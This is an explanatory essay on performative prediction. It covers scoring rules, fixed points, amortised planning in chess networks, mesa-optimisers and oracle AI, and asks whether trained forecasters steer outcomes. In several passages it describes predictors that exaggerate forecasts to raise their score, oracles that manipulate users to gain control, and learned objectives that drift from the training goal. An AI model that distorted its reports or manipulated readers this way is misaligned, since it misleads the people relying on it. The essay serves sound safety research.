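# Planning in feedforward predictors and in models that reason towards an objective

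## Prediction, planning and what happens in one forward pass

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. Forecasts of bank runs can do this. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone on the same day, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and then decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each turn out accurate if published.

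Suppose the newspaper can choose between two systems. The first is a function, fitted to past cases, that turns balance sheets, deposit flows and news into a probability. The second contains a model of the readers and a scoring rule, which is a formula that grades forecasts against outcomes. For each possible forecast, it works out how readers would react and what score would follow, then prints the forecast with the highest expected score. Under the usual scoring rules, a self-fulfilling forecast of 90 per cent gets a higher expected score than a self-fulfilling forecast of 60 per cent, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict. The second system would therefore print 90 per cent rather than 60, and more depositors would lose their bank as a result.

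Both systems output a single number, and on a given day they might output the same one. They differ in how they compute it, which for a neural network is not obvious from its inputs and outputs.

### One pass, and the loop around it

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers to the output. Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the network, so easy and hard questions get the same number of steps. During the pass, no layer can send its result back to an earlier one. A model that produces its forecast in a single forward pass is a feedforward predictor.

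A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Developers train it by having it predict each token in existing text from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the probabilities and not on how the network computes them, the network could lower it by looking up common phrases, modeling the writer's situation or using some form of planning.

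In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat language models as predictors in this sense. They also assume that the models they analyse are myopic, meaning that a model gives the best prediction for each output separately and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They did not measure whether any network is myopic.

Each forward pass of a language model gives probabilities for the next token. A sampling routine picks one, and that token joins the input for the next pass. So the model is feedforward within a single token, but over a longer answer it is a loop that reads its own text. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, later passes can also reuse intermediate results from earlier positions, but those results only move up through the layers. The written token carries a result from the top layer back to the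 bottom. A model that writes a thousand tokens of working before it answers therefore gets a thousand passes in sequence, each able to build on the last. Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors expected a model that reasons step by step in text (a chain of thought) to solve tasks that it cannot solve in a single forward pass, if only because it gets more computation.

### Three things called planning

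People use the word "planning" for at least three different processes, and any of them can produce the same chess move. In one position, Black has a king on h8, pawns on g7 and h7, and a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen on c4 with a clear diagonal to g8. White moves the queen to g8, which gives check but sacrifices the queen. The king cannot take it because the knight guards that square, so the rook must. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black's own pieces fill every square around the king.

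*Look-ahead* means representing future steps and using them for the present output. A network shows look-ahead here if its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) encode the knight's later arrival on f7 while it computes the queen move, and that encoding helps produce the queen move. The network does not have to consider any other move.

*Search* means generating several candidates, evaluating them and selecting one. A chess program playing White lists its legal moves, plays each on an internal board, adds Black's possible replies and its own replies to those, and returns the move whose line it rates best. A queen sacrifice that looks bad one move deep can turn out to win when the program looks two moves further ahead.

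*Deliberate reasoning about how to achieve an objective* starts from the objective. A model that writes before it answers might note that a knight check from f7 would be mate if the rook didn't guard f7 and the king couldn't step to g8. It could then look for a move that removes both obstacles, and find that a queen on g8 draws the rook away from defending f7 and onto the king's escape square. Because the objective is part of the reasoning, the model can break it into sub-goals and invent, test and discard ways to achieve it. The model may well search along the way, but it doesn't have to be given the candidates.

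In the newspaper example, a forecaster with look-ahead may represent depositors reading the number and queueing outside the branch. It needs to do this for the number to be accurate, but this alone doesn't give it a preference between 10 per cent and 90 per cent. A search over forecasts does create a preference if it ranks them by score. A forecaster that reasons deliberately could also use means other than the choice of number, such as wording the forecast to alarm people.

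### Amortised planning

Searching is hard to distinguish from other computation because training can do the work of a search in advance. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the company Conjecture, borrows the distinction between direct and amortised optimisers from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimiser assesses its options and picks the best, while an amortised optimiser applies a learned mapping from inputs to solutions. In amortised planning, one forward pass produces the answer that a search would have found.

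The clearest demonstration again comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that uses search, to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take Stockfish roughly 8,864 days to compute one after another. They then trained transformers to reproduce the estimates. The largest, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, counting only those where it got the whole sequence of moves right. It also reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so plain recall cannot explain the result.

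The network behind those figures takes a position and one move and returns the move's value. To play, a small program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest value. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as using no explicit search, and nothing plays out sequences of moves, but on the broad definition above it is still a search one move deep that uses a feedforward network to evaluate each move. They also trained a version that is the purer case of amortised planning, because it picks Stockfish's preferred move directly, in one pass, from the 1,968 codes for possible moves.

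Amortisation does not recover all the strength that search provides. Stockfish, given the same 50 milliseconds per move as when it labelled the data, solved 99.8 per cent of the puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues also tested two other engines with and without search. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was rated 1777 in their tournament when its policy network chose moves alone, and 2470 with 400 simulated lines of play. Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, was rated 2292 without search and 2858 with it. With gaps of that size, the version with search would be expected to score well over 90 per cent of the points against the version without it.

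It is unclear whether the one-pass network plans when it puts the queen on g8. The move's consequences explain it in one sense, because Stockfish's searches over a huge number of other positions found that moves of this sort lead to mate, and training stored the pattern in the network. But those searches took place before the game, and the network may represent nothing about a knight on f7 when it chooses the move. Its playing record is not enough to determine whether it does. In practice, the network differs from a search engine in how it can be given a new aim. A programmer can replace the search engine's evaluation and it will immediately play for the new aim, whereas the network would need new training.

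The same could happen with forecasts. If developers trained a network on forecasts that a score-maximising search had picked, it could output 90 per cent for the bank in a single pass without comparing any alternatives. So a single pass rules out drafting and revising, but it does not by itself rule out steering, which depends on what training rewarded.

### Optimised for a purpose, or optimising for one

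Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the standard vocabulary for this. They distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well because a designer looked through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself runs no optimisation. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour.

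Training is an optimiser in this sense, since gradient descent searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. Training may sometimes produce a network that runs its own optimisation process. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* (from the Greek for "below", the counterpart of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network trained to reach doors may end up seeking red things, and nobody will notice until it meets a blue door.

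When would training produce a searcher and not a stock of tuned habits? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Measure optimisation in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend and faces N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. It can build a network that does x bits of optimisation for itself at run time, at a cost of f(x), and spread the rest over the N situations. Each situation then receives

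(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bit of run-time optimisation uses up 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, moving one bit to run time removes 5 bits of tuning from each kind and gives back 1, so learned habits do better. With 1,000 kinds, it removes only 0.05 bits from each and still gives back 1, so a system that searches does better. Varied tasks therefore favour mesa-optimisers. A fixed number of layers works against them because it limits computing time. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a network able to save and recall intermediate results gets more time to finish its computations, which softens the limit. A language model can do this by reading back its own text.

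They also suggested in 2019 that a plain network trained by reinforcement learning to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like an internal tree search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a plain network that played very well, but it learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than by reinforcement learning, so it is not quite a test of that suggestion. Strong play is also compatible with either an internal search or an enormous collection of heuristics, and under the 2019 definition, determining which one the network uses requires examining its internals.

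### Oracles

Much of the interest in pure predictors comes from a proposal for making very capable AI safe. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. A superintelligent agent could act directly on a flawed goal, whereas an oracle leaves the acting to people, who can check an answer, ignore it or ask something else. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom still thought the approach hard to make safe.

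Users can still build an agent from a model that only predicts, by running a search over actions outside it. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, considers someone who uses a predictor to forecast the camera footage that would follow each possible action, and always takes the action whose forecast shows the most happy people. The result could be a world where people merely look happy on camera.

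The bank run shows the other difficulty, that an oracle's answer can affect what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argued that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating their users through their answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true, and free to choose its wording, may well choose wording that makes the answer come true. This defeats the purpose of asking about future dangers, since a useful warning leads people to prevent what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. A mechanism occasionally withholds the answer from the users, and the oracle always gives the forecast that would be best if its answer were withheld. For the newspaper, that is the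 probability of a run if the forecast were never published.

All of this assumes an oracle that tries to maximise its score. Oesterheld and colleagues make the assumption explicit. Their expert, human or machine, has beliefs about how each possible report would change the outcome, and reports whatever maximises its expected score. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on which they based the paper, concludes that such oracles "essentially act like agents", but lists the maximising among its simplifying and potentially inaccurate assumptions. Two of the same researchers, Treutlein and Hudson, describe an alternative in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A model trained on historical data may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs about the world and never learn to influence the world through them, because its outputs could not have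 changed the data. Neither description comes from looking inside a network, which leaves the question of whether a theory of predictors that choose their forecasts applies to networks that only compute them.

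## What the theory assumes about a predictor

In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, the score-maximising predictor reports a probability p for some event. An influence function f gives the probability of the event once the predictor has reported p, so f(p) is what the predictor believes after allowing for the effect of its own report. With S for the scoring rule, the predictor reports whichever p maximises

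S(p, f(p)),

which is its expected score with its own influence included. Such a report is performatively optimal, a term from earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues on machine-learning models that change the data they go on to face. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, so that it is still accurate after people have read it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can only rely on a forecast that is close to the probability it leaves behind. They find that performatively optimal reports are usually not fixed points.

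### Scoring rules

Take first an event that the forecast cannot affect, with probability q. The expected score of a report p is

S(p, q) = q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0),

where 1 means that the event happens and 0 that it does not. A rule is strictly proper if, for every q, this expected score is highest at p = q and nowhere else. The logarithmic rule pays log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, which is the training penalty of language models with the sign reversed. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (p − y)², where y is the outcome. A forecaster who reports 0.7 under the quadratic rule gets 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. Both rules are strictly proper.

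Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that every strictly proper rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a strictly convex function, meaning a curve that bends upwards everywhere like the cross-section of a bowl, and g is its slope. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1. For the logarithmic rule, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) and g(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

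Geometrically, reporting p selects the straight line that touches the bowl-shaped graph of G at p, and the expected score is the height of that line at q. Each such line lies below the graph everywhere else, so the line that is highest at q is the one that touches the graph there. The honest report, q, selects that line and has an expected score of G(q).

### Why extreme fixed points score higher

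At a fixed point the true probability equals the report, so the expected score is G(p). A symmetric rule, which treats the two outcomes alike, has a G that is lowest at one half and rises towards 0 and 1. If several forecasts would be accurate once made, the forecaster therefore gets the highest expected score by reporting the one furthest from one half. For the newspaper's bank, the quadratic rule gives 0.76 for an accurate forecast of 60 per cent and 0.91 for an accurate forecast of either 10 or 90 per cent. The forecaster therefore has no reason to prefer a bank that probably survives to one that probably fails.

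An asymmetric scoring rule can favour one outcome, but it cannot make a fixed point between two others score best, because a strictly convex curve is higher at at least one end of an interval than at any point inside it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with more than two outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of others never scores best among the fixed points.

A flat G would remove the pull towards extremes, since all honest reports would score the same, but it would also remove the forecaster's reason to be accurate. Its slope would be zero, so every report would get the same score whatever happened. The convexity that makes honest reports score best for events the forecaster can't influence also rewards making events predictable.

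### A worked example

Suppose a website forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and people are more willing to contribute if they expect it to succeed. Let

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7).

Each four points added to the forecast raise the true probability by one point. The only fixed point is 0.70.

The expected score under the quadratic rule can be split into two losses:

S(p, q) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

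The loss from uncertainty about the event is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half and zero when q is 0 or 1. The loss from misreporting is (p − q)². A forecaster without influence over the event can reduce only the misreporting loss, by reporting honestly, while one with influence can also reduce the uncertainty loss by making the campaign more likely to succeed.

| Report p | True probability f(p) | Uncertainty loss | Misreporting loss | Expected score |
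|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6750 | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.775 |
| 0.70 | 0.7000 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.790 |
| 0.71 | 0.7025 | 0.2090 | 0.0001 | 0.791 |
| 0.80 | 0.7250 | 0.1994 | 0.0056 | 0.795 |
| 0.90 | 0.7500 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 | 0.790 |
| 1.00 | 0.7750 | 0.1744 | 0.0506 | 0.775 |

Substituting f(p) for q gives an expected score of 0.475 + 0.8p − 0.5p², or equivalently 0.795 − 0.5(p − 0.8)². The best report is therefore 0.80, although the true probability is then 0.725. The honest report of 0.70 is unstable because moving to 0.71 cuts the uncertainty loss by about 0.0010 and adds less than 0.0001 of misreporting loss, which is the square of a small error. The misreporting loss grows faster as the report moves further away, and at 0.80 another small step would add as much misreporting loss as it removed uncertainty loss.

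The forecaster gains only 0.005 by exaggerating, while a reader who trusts the forecast overestimates the campaign's chances by 7.5 percentage points. A reader who knew f could work out the true probability from the report, but Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the people asking for the forecast don't know f. In the same situation, the forecaster exaggerates less under the logarithmic rule. The best report is about 0.77, and the true probability is then about 0.72.

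Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already studied this kind of influence for events with two outcomes. In Chan's "drift" model, the true probability moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast, as in the crowdfunding example, where α is 0.25. For that example, Chan's formula for the best report under the quadratic rule, with no penalty for misreporting, also gives 0.80. In Chan's second model, confident forecasts push the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. The best report is then less extreme than the true probability, so the direction of the error depends on how people respond to the forecast.

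Chan also considered whether audits could help, where an auditor sometimes catches a misreporting expert and imposes a fine. The chance of being caught grows with the size of the misreport. Larger fines bring the best report closer to the honest one, but under a strictly proper rule no fine makes the two equal unless the original probability is 0, one half or 1. The reason is the one in the table, since the expected fine for a very small exaggeration is smaller still. Paying the expert a constant amount and keeping the audit does work, because then only the fine depends on the report. Chan compares this to a salary and doubts that it carries over to algorithms, because it is unclear how anyone would fine one. The audit also requires some knowledge of the true probability, which the forecast was meant to provide.

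### The size of the error

The same reasoning works for any smooth rule. When the forecaster raises p slightly, its expected score changes at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p),

where the dash marks a rate of change. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1 this rate is zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the inaccuracy of the report. On the right, f′(p) measures how strongly the event responds to the forecast, g(p) how much score the predictor can gain by shifting the event's probability, and g′(p) how sharply the rule penalises misreporting. In the crowdfunding example these are 0.25, 0.6 and 2, so the inaccuracy is 0.075.

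A fixed point has no inaccuracy, so it can be the best report only if f′(p) is zero, meaning that a small change in the forecast would have no effect, or g(p) is zero, meaning that the fixed point lies at the bottom of the bowl. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for an influence function drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, this coincidence has probability zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. They also prove that for any strictly proper rule and any p strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence function for which p is the only fixed point and some other report scores higher.

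When a forecast strongly influences the outcome, the forecaster can score best by reporting certainty. In the paper's bank run example, a forecast of p makes the true probability of a run f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). An accurate forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.91 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 100 per cent makes the true probability 94.6 per cent and scores 0.946, the highest possible score. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the best reports under the quadratic rule are often at or near 0 or 1. The logarithmic rule prevents a report of certainty here because the penalty would be infinite if that report were wrong.

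Their Theorem 3 limits the inaccuracy for any number of outcomes. Here p and f(p) are lists of probabilities, and the bars measure length in the ordinary geometric sense:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

‖Df(p)‖ is the largest factor by which a small change in the report can move the true probabilities, and γ is the smallest curvature of G at p. The proof considers a small move from the best report p towards the true probabilities f(p). This move cannot raise the expected score, because p is already the best report. But it reduces the misreporting loss at a rate of at least γ‖p − f(p)‖², so the accompanying shift in the outcomes must lower the expected score at least as fast. That shift lowers the score at a rate of at most ‖g(p)‖ × ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖p − f(p)‖. Dividing both rates by γ‖p − f(p)‖ gives the bound.

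For two outcomes, the bound limits the error in the reported probability to half the slope of f under the quadratic rule and to about 0.22 times the slope under the logarithmic rule. In the example, where the slope is 0.25, the largest possible errors are 12.5 and about 5.6 percentage points.

A nearly accurate report can still be far from the only fixed point. In one of the paper's constructions, a forecast of p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p up to p = 0.8, and f(p) stays at 0.8 after that. The only honest forecast is 80 per cent, which scores 0.84 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of zero makes the true probability 2.4 per cent and scores 0.976. The forecaster has turned a likely event into a very unlikely one while misreporting by only 2.4 points. This requires the event's probability to change almost one for one with the forecast, so checking forecasts against outcomes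 is a poor test for steering where the forecast's influence is strongest.

### What a better scoring rule can repair

Whoever sets the rule usually cannot change f, but can choose g. If g(p)/g′(p) is small everywhere, the best report is always close to the truth. With two outcomes, an exponential rule with g(p) = e^(Kp) achieves this when K is large, because g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K at every p. If the slope of f is at most 0.25, setting K to 25 keeps the error below one percentage point.

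The drawback is that the rule makes the stakes very uneven. With K at 25, it penalizes a small misreport about 270,000 times as heavily near 0.75 as near 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, since the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They point out that an AI model trained on such a rule might predict much less accurately where the stakes are low. Paying a human expert under such a rule would require millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another.

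This repair makes reports accurate, but the forecaster still prefers some fixed points to others. The exponential G rises with p, so the forecaster prefers the fixed point that makes the event most likely, which for the bank is the 90 per cent forecast. Swapping the two outcomes in the formula would make it prefer the 10 per cent forecast, but somebody would have to know in advance which outcome is good.

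With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule makes the error arbitrarily small for every influence function of a given strength. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Honest reports along one contour of G all have the same expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an influence function under which moving the report along a contour moves the true probabilities to where G is higher. Moving the report lowers the forecaster's expected score slightly, but the change in the true probabilities raises it by more. This cannot happen with two outcomes, because the possible forecasts form a line and the report cannot move sideways along a contour.

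When influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the strength of influence, but the constant in the proof is only roughly 0.013. For an influence of 0.1, the proof establishes an error of at least about 0.001, which hardly matters in practice. The theorem rules out a perfect repair but does not show how good an imperfect one could be.

A later paper, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), changes the question put to the forecaster by making forecasts conditional on other facts. If a forecast of a bank run influences the run only by affecting whether the central bank guarantees deposits, then the probability of a run given a guarantee does not depend on the forecast. This ensures that a correct forecast exists, but the usual proper scoring rules can still fail to elicit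 it. For example, the forecaster could try to bring about whichever central bank decision makes a run easier to predict. The paper proves a general impossibility result and gives two ways round it, one of which applies when the forecast informs a decision.

### The simulations

To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes with the quadratic rule. They represented influence by a matrix A, so that f(p) = Ap, and drew each column of A uniformly at random from all probability distributions over the outcomes. For each matrix, they found the fixed point and the performatively optimal report. They generated 1,000 matrices and stopped 52 runs that had not finished within 120 seconds, which left 948.

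The mean inaccuracy, ‖p − f(p)‖, was 0.100, which is about the error produced by moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. Inaccuracy correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from a uniform distribution (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence over events (0.31).

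These figures describe random matrices that nobody fitted to the behaviour of a real audience. The regression line in the paper implies an average influence of about 0.56, so a change in the forecast could move the outcome by more than half as much. By Theorem 3, the error must fall as influence weakens, so forecasts that few people act on would be much more accurate. The simulations do show that when influence is strong, large errors can occur without a specially constructed influence function.

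### Five assumptions about the predictor

All these results assume a predictor that has explicit beliefs, knows f, can compare candidate forecasts, selects among them by expected score, and has the score as its actual goal. A system that lacks any of these properties may still produce inaccurate or harmful forecasts, but the theorems give no reason to expect it to.

Oesterheld and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the predictor has explicit beliefs. They need this assumption because a report is dishonest only if it differs from something the predictor believes. In the crowdfunding example, the predictor must represent 0.725 in some form while it reports 0.80. If a neural network's only estimate is the number it outputs, it has no separate belief for the output to misrepresent.

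Their problem setting explicitly assumes that the expert knows f. The expert must therefore have a belief about what would follow from every possible report, including reports the expert has never made. Records of past forecasts show only what followed published reports. The expert can still be uncertain about how people will react, since f can average over whatever the expert is unsure of.

The paper implicitly assumes that the predictor can compare candidate forecasts, because it has the predictor maximise S(p, f(p)) over all possible p. It does not say what computation would do this. Some dishonesty does not require a complete search, because a predictor at 0.70 only has to find that 0.71 would score higher. But the predictor must still make that comparison when it forecasts, unless training has already stored the result.

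The paper explicitly assumes that the predictor selects its report by expected score and, importantly, that it counts the report's own effect on the outcome. A predictor could know f and aim for a high score, yet still treat the outcome's probability as given while it adjusts its report. It would then stop adjusting only at a fixed point, a possibility the paper discusses as performative stability and stop-gradient. Aiming for a high score therefore does not by itself determine which report the predictor makes. Oesterheld and colleagues relate the difference to decision theory. An agent that treats its own report as evidence about the outcome would choose the performatively optimal report, whereas one that considers only what its report causes, and believes that it does not cause the outcome's probability, would settle on a fixed point.

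The main text begins with an expert who already wants to maximise the score, and it doesn't argue that a predictor would have this goal. An appendix on machine learning cautions that a trained model may pursue a different objective when it makes new predictions, like the maze network that seeks red things instead of doors. A theorem about the quadratic scoring rule would not predict such a model's forecasts.

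## Whether training on past data produces a predictor that steers outcomes

Developers train a predictor by adjusting its weights, example by example, in the direction that would have raised its score, rather than by writing a goal into it. Whether this produces a predictor that steers outcomes depends first on whether the calculation of that direction includes the forecast's influence on the outcome. Ordinary training leaves that influence out, but reinforcement learning on live outcomes includes it.

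### What a gradient step rewards

On the crowdfunding website, a forecast of p makes the probability of success f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7). Suppose the developers publish a forecast of 0.80 and, after the campaign ends, adjust the forecast slightly for the next campaign of the same kind. Once they know the outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the quadratic score depends only on p, and its slope is 2(y − p). With a step size of 0.01, a success raises the forecast by 0.004 and a failure lowers it by 0.016. Campaigns with a forecast of 0.80 succeed 72.5 per cent of the time, so the forecast falls by 0.0015 on average. It keeps falling until it reaches 0.70, where the effects of successes and failures cancel out.

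The forecast of 0.80 did influence the campaign, which would have had a 70 per cent chance after an honest forecast. The update takes no account of this, because it treats the outcome as given while it adjusts the forecast. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, after the software command that keeps a gradient from passing through part of a calculation. Treutlein and Hudson show that for any strictly proper rule the average update is proportional to

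g′(p)(f(p) − p).

This points from the forecast towards the true probability, and it is zero at a fixed point.

The slope of the expected score S(p, f(p)) is the same expression plus f′(p)g(p), which is the reward for influence. At a forecast of 0.70, the stop-gradient part is zero and the influence part is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, so a method that followed the full slope would raise the forecast. At 0.80, the two parts are −0.15 and 0.15, and 0.80 is performatively optimal because they cancel.

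A forecast p* is performatively *stable* if no other report scores higher against f(p*), the probability that p* brings about, so that S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every p. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report for a fixed probability is that probability, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson also describe this as a game between two parts of one predictor. One part sets the forecast to match the beliefs, and the other sets the beliefs to match what would follow the forecast. Unless the forecast is a fixed point, at least one part can do better by changing its own choice.

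Policy gradients, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods, follow the full slope if the outcomes are live. The model varies its forecasts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more frequent. If the website publishes 0.70 for half of its campaigns and 0.80 for the other half, the average scores are 0.790 and 0.795, so training favours 0.80. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this again leads to performatively optimal reports. The same happens if a model learns to estimate the score of each possible forecast and then reports the one with the highest estimate.

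A policy gradient can teach a model to exaggerate even if the model doesn't represent contributors, because it reinforces the forecasts that earned extra score. In this example, however, scores vary so much by luck that the website would need roughly 17,000 campaigns at each forecast before the difference reached two standard errors. If the forecasts had a stronger influence, far fewer campaigns would be enough.

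### Where retraining settles

Developers can also retrain a model in rounds, each time fitting it to the outcomes that followed its last forecast. The crowdfunding forecast starts at 0.80 and moves to 0.725, then 0.706, then 0.702. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining gap to 0.70.

Full retraining converges to a fixed point of f from nearby forecasts if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, while small gradient steps only require a slope below 1. The difference matters for self-defeating forecasts, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic service predicts a jam. Suppose the fixed point is 0.50 and the slope is −1.5. Retraining from 0.52 gives 0.47 and then 0.545, so the forecast moves further from the fixed point each time. Gradient steps of size 0.1 under the quadratic rule would halve that distance at every step.

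The bank run has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, because f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Where retraining ends depends on where it starts:

| Rounds of retraining | First forecast 50% | First forecast 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |
| Limit | 10% | 90% |

The slope of f is 0.40 at the lowest fixed point and 0.64 at the highest, so retraining shrinks small deviations from either. At the fixed point of 60 per cent, the slope is 1.225, so small deviations grow. Repeated retraining therefore moves a first forecast of 59 per cent to 10 per cent, and one of 61 per cent to 90 per cent.

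This process involves no planning, because each round only copies the frequency of runs that followed the last forecast. But if the first model learned from a financial crisis and starts at 70 per cent, the newspaper ends up publishing an accurate forecast of 90 per cent, and the bank usually suffers a run. A self-fulfilling forecast is therefore poor evidence that a predictor steers. Changing the scoring rule would be a better test. Retraining settles on the same forecasts under every strictly proper rule, whereas a predictor that maximises its score would change its forecast if a different outcome earned a higher score under the new rule.

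A policy gradient trained on live bank runs with small steps would also end in different places from the two starts, but neither forecast would be accurate. From 50 per cent, the forecast would fall to about 3 per cent, where the true probability is about 8 per cent. From 70 per cent, it would rise to 100 per cent, where the true probability is 94.6 per cent. The method follows the local gradient of the reward, so it can miss the best report overall.

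*Predictors as Agents*, an online post, argued that ordinary predictive training would also favour whichever fixed point is easiest to predict. In its example, Bob asks an AI system what his colleague Alice will do. If the system predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he tries to make peace and she supports him. The post claimed that the system would output whichever of the two outcomes was easier to predict.

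The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the system assigns 70 per cent probability to future A and 30 per cent to future B, and people bring about whichever future it describes to them. A then happens 70 per cent of the time, so the probabilities already match the outcomes. Training can improve the details of both descriptions, but it doesn't raise B's probability, even if B is easier to describe well. The author now expects the final probabilities to reflect which fixed points are simpler for the model to learn. This correction holds for stop-gradient training. If the developers instead rewarded each description by how well it came true, training would raise B's probability, and the original argument would apply.

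A thought experiment about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic shows how optimisation can arise outside the learning algorithm. Someone who tends to follow the machine's predictions keeps asking it what they will do next. The first predictions make the person's behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, and the predictions the person follows most readily persist. The machine and its user arrive at a fixed point together, although the machine never searches for one. A model good enough to anticipate this process might predict the result directly, and part of the search for a fixed point would then take place inside the model.

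### Reinforcement learning on resolved questions

Developers now use policy gradients to train forecasters. This method can reward influence, but not when the outcomes were settled before the model made its forecasts. Suppose the crowdfunding model trains on campaigns that ended before it existed, of which 70 per cent succeeded. A forecast of 0.70 now scores 0.79 on average and a forecast of 0.80 scores 0.78, so the same algorithm favours the honest report. In the formula, f′(p) is zero because no forecast can change a past campaign, and the term that rewards influence disappears.

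Several recent forecasting models learned this way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes reasoning models trained on 100,000 historical questions, 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic. The models read news articles from before the prediction date and estimated how each question would resolve. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had a model gather its own evidence from the web, and filtered out information published after each question's cutoff. They used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and rewarded the model by the Brier score, which is equivalent to the quadratic rule. Their algorithm, GRPO, is a policy gradient method that reinforces answers that do better than the model's other answers to the same question. Such a model could learn a great deal about research and calibration, but its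 forecasts could not increase its reward by influencing events that had already happened.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses prices from busy prediction markets as the target, because a single outcome depends heavily on chance. A forecast can't change a recorded price or a recorded outcome. A live price would be easier to influence than most events, since a forecast would only have to persuade traders.

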